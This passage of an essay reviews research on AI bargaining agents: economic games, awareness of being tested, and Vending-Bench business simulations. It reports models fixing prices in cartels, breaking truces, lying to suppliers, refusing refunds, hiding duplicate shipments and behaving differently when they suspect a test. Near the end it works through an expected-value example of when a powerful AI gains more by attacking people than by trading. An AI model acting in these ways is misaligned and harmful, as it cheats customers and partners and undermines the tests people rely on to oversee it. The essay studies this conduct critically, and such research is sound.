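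Language had less effect on who got the money. In the ultimatum game, neither side's average payoff in the other languages differed significantly from its payoff in English. In a price negotiation with a surplus of 20, sellers got 36 percent of the surplus in English and 40 to 41 percent in the other languages, a difference that could be due to chance. In a third game, models swapped two kinds of resources, trading about 16 units in English and almost 19 in the other languages. The two players' holdings always add up to 60 units, so the extra trading created no value by the game's own measure, although Sinha and colleagues interpret it as richer exploration.

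They warn that a model that is cooperative in English may become adversarial in another language. The data support a milder claim, that more offers fail in some languages and proposers make lower opening offers in Punjabi, at least with models of this age.

### Famous games

Werner Güth and colleagues ran the first ultimatum experiment in 1982, and models' training data now includes four decades of papers and textbooks about the game. A model could therefore repeat an answer from that text instead of working one out. It is hard to say which way this would push the results, because the repeated answer could be the theoretical offer of almost nothing or the roughly 40 percent that people offer in experiments.

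The best way to check whether a model is relying on a remembered answer is to change the game so that the answer is wrong. Most of Bin Tareaf's models kept playing as before when refusing became advantageous, while the much newer models that Yao and colleagues tested were not misled by an altered contract. Familiarity with the games may therefore be a smaller problem for frontier models than it was for older ones.

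However, both checks changed numbers and kept the familiar structure. When Dong and colleagues rewrote the descriptions instead, a model's choices under one description often didn't carry over to another, so a result for "the dictator game" may apply only to one description of it.

### Does the model know that it is a test?

Economic games are easy to recognise as experiments, because people in real negotiations rarely ask each other to divide 100 points and explain the payoffs in a formula. If models behave better when a prompt looks like a test, the games will overstate how fair they are.

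Some evidence for this comes from outside bargaining. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines whether a model's own values bias its answers. In one task, the prompt ties a donation to the answer. Most models' reasoning showed few signs that they suspected an evaluation. When the prompt said the task was an evaluation, they mentioned testing more often and the bias shrank greatly.

*Value Leakage* concludes that hidden suspicion of a test is unlikely to explain the original bias, because a model that already knew it was being tested wouldn't react to being told. This is reasonable if a model either knows or doesn't, but one that half suspects a test could still react to confirmation. For bargaining experiments, it is more worrying that labelling the scenario a test changed behaviour at all.

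Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to rule out that it knows it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of models that get high scores in ways the designers did not intend, found that frontier models very rarely mentioned being tested. It treats that rate as a lower bound, since a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. It also cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress this awareness, which made harmful actions more likely in some scenarios built to tempt the model.

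Models don't always act more generously when a game looks like a test, though. The hold-up game was highly artificial, and the model buyers still offered almost nothing. A model may treat maximising its payoff as the correct answer if it recognises an economics problem, but favour restraint if it recognises a test of its character. Awareness of being tested could therefore bias results in opposite directions in different games, and correcting for it would require running the same game with and without signs of a test.

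### A year in business

Running a vending machine gives a model fewer clues about which answer is expected. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year of running one in San Francisco, starting with $500. The model searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and answers customers. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after a deal, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. According to the prompt, only the final bank balance counts.

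In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. The models can write to one another, trade and make agreements, but each gets its own score.

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, working with Andon Labs, had 20 commercial models manage a business. The prompts contained no instructions for or against cutting corners. According to Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, the misconduct included passing off defects as normal variation, inventing company policies to avoid returns, and fixing prices with competitors. Three agents formed a cartel that they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member discovered that another was charging less than the agreed price.

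Soltes says that this misconduct was deliberate, based on the reasoning the models wrote. One of his examples has more to do with cost than greed. The simulation charged the agents for every token they generated, so considering a refund request cost money on top of the refund itself, and some agents began dismissing most requests without review. A one-round game doesn't reproduce this situation, and a model that would grant a fair refund when asked once may stop considering requests by the hundredth.

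#### Claude Opus 5 and its truces

In July 2026, Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 5 in the Arena. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports the figures from Andon's post. Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its competitors across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. In six Arena games it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. (TechRepublic also gives $11,182 as Opus 5's balance in this competition, but Andon lists that figure as its average when playing alone.)

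Opus 5 noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements, such as dividing up the products or setting minimum prices. The agents could report problems to management, but every report received the same automatic reply, that management "may or may not" act on it. No action followed. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that, with no clear penalty, ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens.

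The count of 11 broken truces doesn't show whether Opus 5 broke a larger share of its agreements or just made more of them, because we don't know how many truces each model made. A model can break a truce only if it has first agreed to one, and Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games.

#### When cooperation is a cartel

Price fixing also shows why a cooperation rate can mislead. In an invented example, two vending machines stand side by side, and each operator buys cans for $1. If both operators charge $3, each sells 40 cans a week. If one cuts the price to $2.50, that operator sells 70 and the other sells 10. If both charge $2.50, each sells 45.

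| Prices | First operator's profit | Second operator's profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both charge $3 | $80 | $80 |
| First charges $2.50, second charges $3 | $105 | $20 |
| Both charge $2.50 | $67.50 | $67.50 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which sticking to $3 counts as cooperating. If both operators do so, together they earn $25 more than if both charged $2.50. But their customers pay $40 more for the 80 cans they still buy, and go without 10 cans they would have bought at the lower price.

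Most of the laboratory games affect only the players, so cooperation looks good for everyone. In a market, the same tendency to cooperate can hurt people outside the group. The Claude Opus and Sonnet models that Affonso tested were among the most cooperative, and Andon Labs found several Claude Opus models fixing prices. The two findings may have a common cause, though neither study was designed to test this.

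#### Different models, different misconduct

By September 2026, the pattern had changed. The table combines the solo results with the descriptions of conduct from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average balance after a year alone | Conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
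| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in every Arena game |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. This matters because models also misremember prices. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a price the current supplier had refused when asked. The new supplier matched the invented quote.

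This is the same kind of bluff that sellers made about their limits in *Used Car Salesbots?*, so that finding seems to carry over to longer tasks. In the vending simulation, the bluff was also clearly profitable in that negotiation, but the honest GPT-6 Astra earned more over the year than any of the models that lied. Lying is evidently not necessary for high profits here. We can't tell from these averages whether Astra would have earned even more by bluffing.

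Other short-game results are harder to generalise. As a buyer in the hold-up game, Opus 5.5 was willing to leave a seller with a large loss, but it repeatedly refused to join a cartel. This might be because price-fixing is illegal, while offering a low price is not. How selfishly a model divides a surplus therefore doesn't tell us which rules it will break to get more.

Soltes and Jung used the same kind of vending simulation as Andon Labs, so the two sets of findings are not independent. Each model also had only a handful of runs. The prompt made the bank balance the only measure of a manager's performance, which puts more pressure on the manager to make money than many employers would.

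### What developers and owners can change

A finding about how "Claude" bargains can be out of date within weeks, because conduct shifted back and forth between successive models in 2026. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels and earned less than earlier Claude models. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Fable 5 a step back towards its deceptive predecessors. Opus 5, which followed in July, formed cartels, but Opus 5.5, which followed in September, did not.

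Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 both earned less than the models before them, but this is weak evidence that good behaviour reduces profit. Opus 5.5's average was about $1,900 below that of Opus 5, and Andon Labs gives a margin of error of about $2,100 for Opus 5 alone. The models also differ in many ways besides their willingness to collude, and the most profitable model on the list never lied.

Owners can also write limits into the instructions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that models were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions. Prohibitions written for the specific task reduced this compliance but usually did not end it. The vending prompt contained no prohibitions. A few explicit ones would probably have prevented some of the misconduct, but owners can't rely on them to prevent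 all of it.

Owners may not want to write specific instructions for their agents. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that, across 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, people cheated significantly more when they could leave the act to an AI agent. The effect was strongest when they only had to set a broad goal. A goal such as "maximise profit" lets an owner benefit from a lie without having asked for one.

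### Real customers

Simulated suppliers and customers may be easier or harder to deal with than real ones. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* talked an AI shop agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all the rest of its stock. The agent lost the strong bargaining position that control over its prices and goods should have given it. The journalists could try one story after another until something worked, which a laboratory game with three offers doesn't allow.

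Andon Labs has also begun a test with real money, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models invent businesses and try to make a profit from actual buyers. An early snapshot lists 15 businesses, which had made 12 sales in total and had all lost money. New businesses often lose money at first, and finding customers is a different task from stocking a vending machine. Still, most of these agents had had little opportunity to exploit anyone.

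*Project Deal* is still better evidence that agents can bargain competently over real goods. But its buyers and sellers were colleagues who had volunteered, and nobody in it or in the newsroom case stood to lose a job or a house.

### Would a much more capable AI keep its bargains with people?

Some writers want to draw a much larger conclusion about AI systems far more capable than any tested here. The most developed case is *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. They start with an AI that has goals people don't share. People might switch it off or retrain it, and the AI might try to disempower them first. Each side then has a reason to attack before the other does, even though both would prefer peace.

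Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. Both sides could then gain from trade. An attack would end the trade, so if the future gains are large enough, both sides do better by keeping the peace, even if the AI isn't kind.

An AI's power can determine whether it does better to trade or to attack, even if its goals and patience stay the same. Suppose that trade is worth 10 a year to the AI, indefinitely, and that it has a discount factor of 0.95 per year. All of that trade is worth 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200 today. Suppose also that a successful attack would be worth 300 and a failed one nothing. If an attack has a 50% chance of success, it is worth 150 on average, and the AI should trade. If the AI is powerful enough to have a 90% chance, an attack is worth 270, and it should attack. Attacking becomes the better choice once the chance of success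 exceeds two in three.

The experiments bear on one part of this reasoning, whether a model that expects to gain later will hold back now. Some models did, such as GPT-4o and sometimes o3 as kings in SovSim, but others destroyed the pool and left themselves worse off, so models can't be assumed to be prudent in this way. More capable models may well be more prudent, but prudence protects the weaker side only while the stronger side needs something from it. The kings that held back did so because the pool would regrow, and they would have earned more if the peasants had taken nothing.

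In nearly all the bargaining games, a program carried out whatever the two sides agreed, so neither could break a deal. In the vending Arena, no program enforced truces or refunds, and Opus 5 broke the truces and ignored the refunds. This supports Salib and Goldstein's emphasis on contracts that courts can enforce. But a court can hold an AI to a contract only if somebody can make the AI comply, and none of the experiments includes a party more powerful than the law.

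Most of the evidence also doesn't cover the AI's own goals, because a model in a bargaining game pursues points that the prompt has given it. *Value Leakage* suggests that models have leanings that affect their answers without an instruction, but a bias in a donation task doesn't show that an AI has a lasting goal it would trade for or fight over. These goals matter because there would be no gains from trade to protect if an AI wanted nothing that people could supply.

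Finally, in the bargaining games a seller can ask for too much and a buyer can bluff, but neither can take anything without a deal. The dictator game and SovSim come closest to allowing this, since one player decides what the others keep. In the vending simulation, GPT-6 Sol kept goods that the supplier had never charged it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. These cases show that a model can trade with a partner and take from it in the same year. They are little evidence of whether an AI would plan an attack, because the opportunities were small and arose from a supplier's mistake.

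The gap in capability was also small. Users of the weaker agent in *Project Deal* lost roughly an eighth of the average price, and their agents could refuse any offer. An AI capable of disempowering people could take away that right of refusal, which was the main protection weaker players had in these games.
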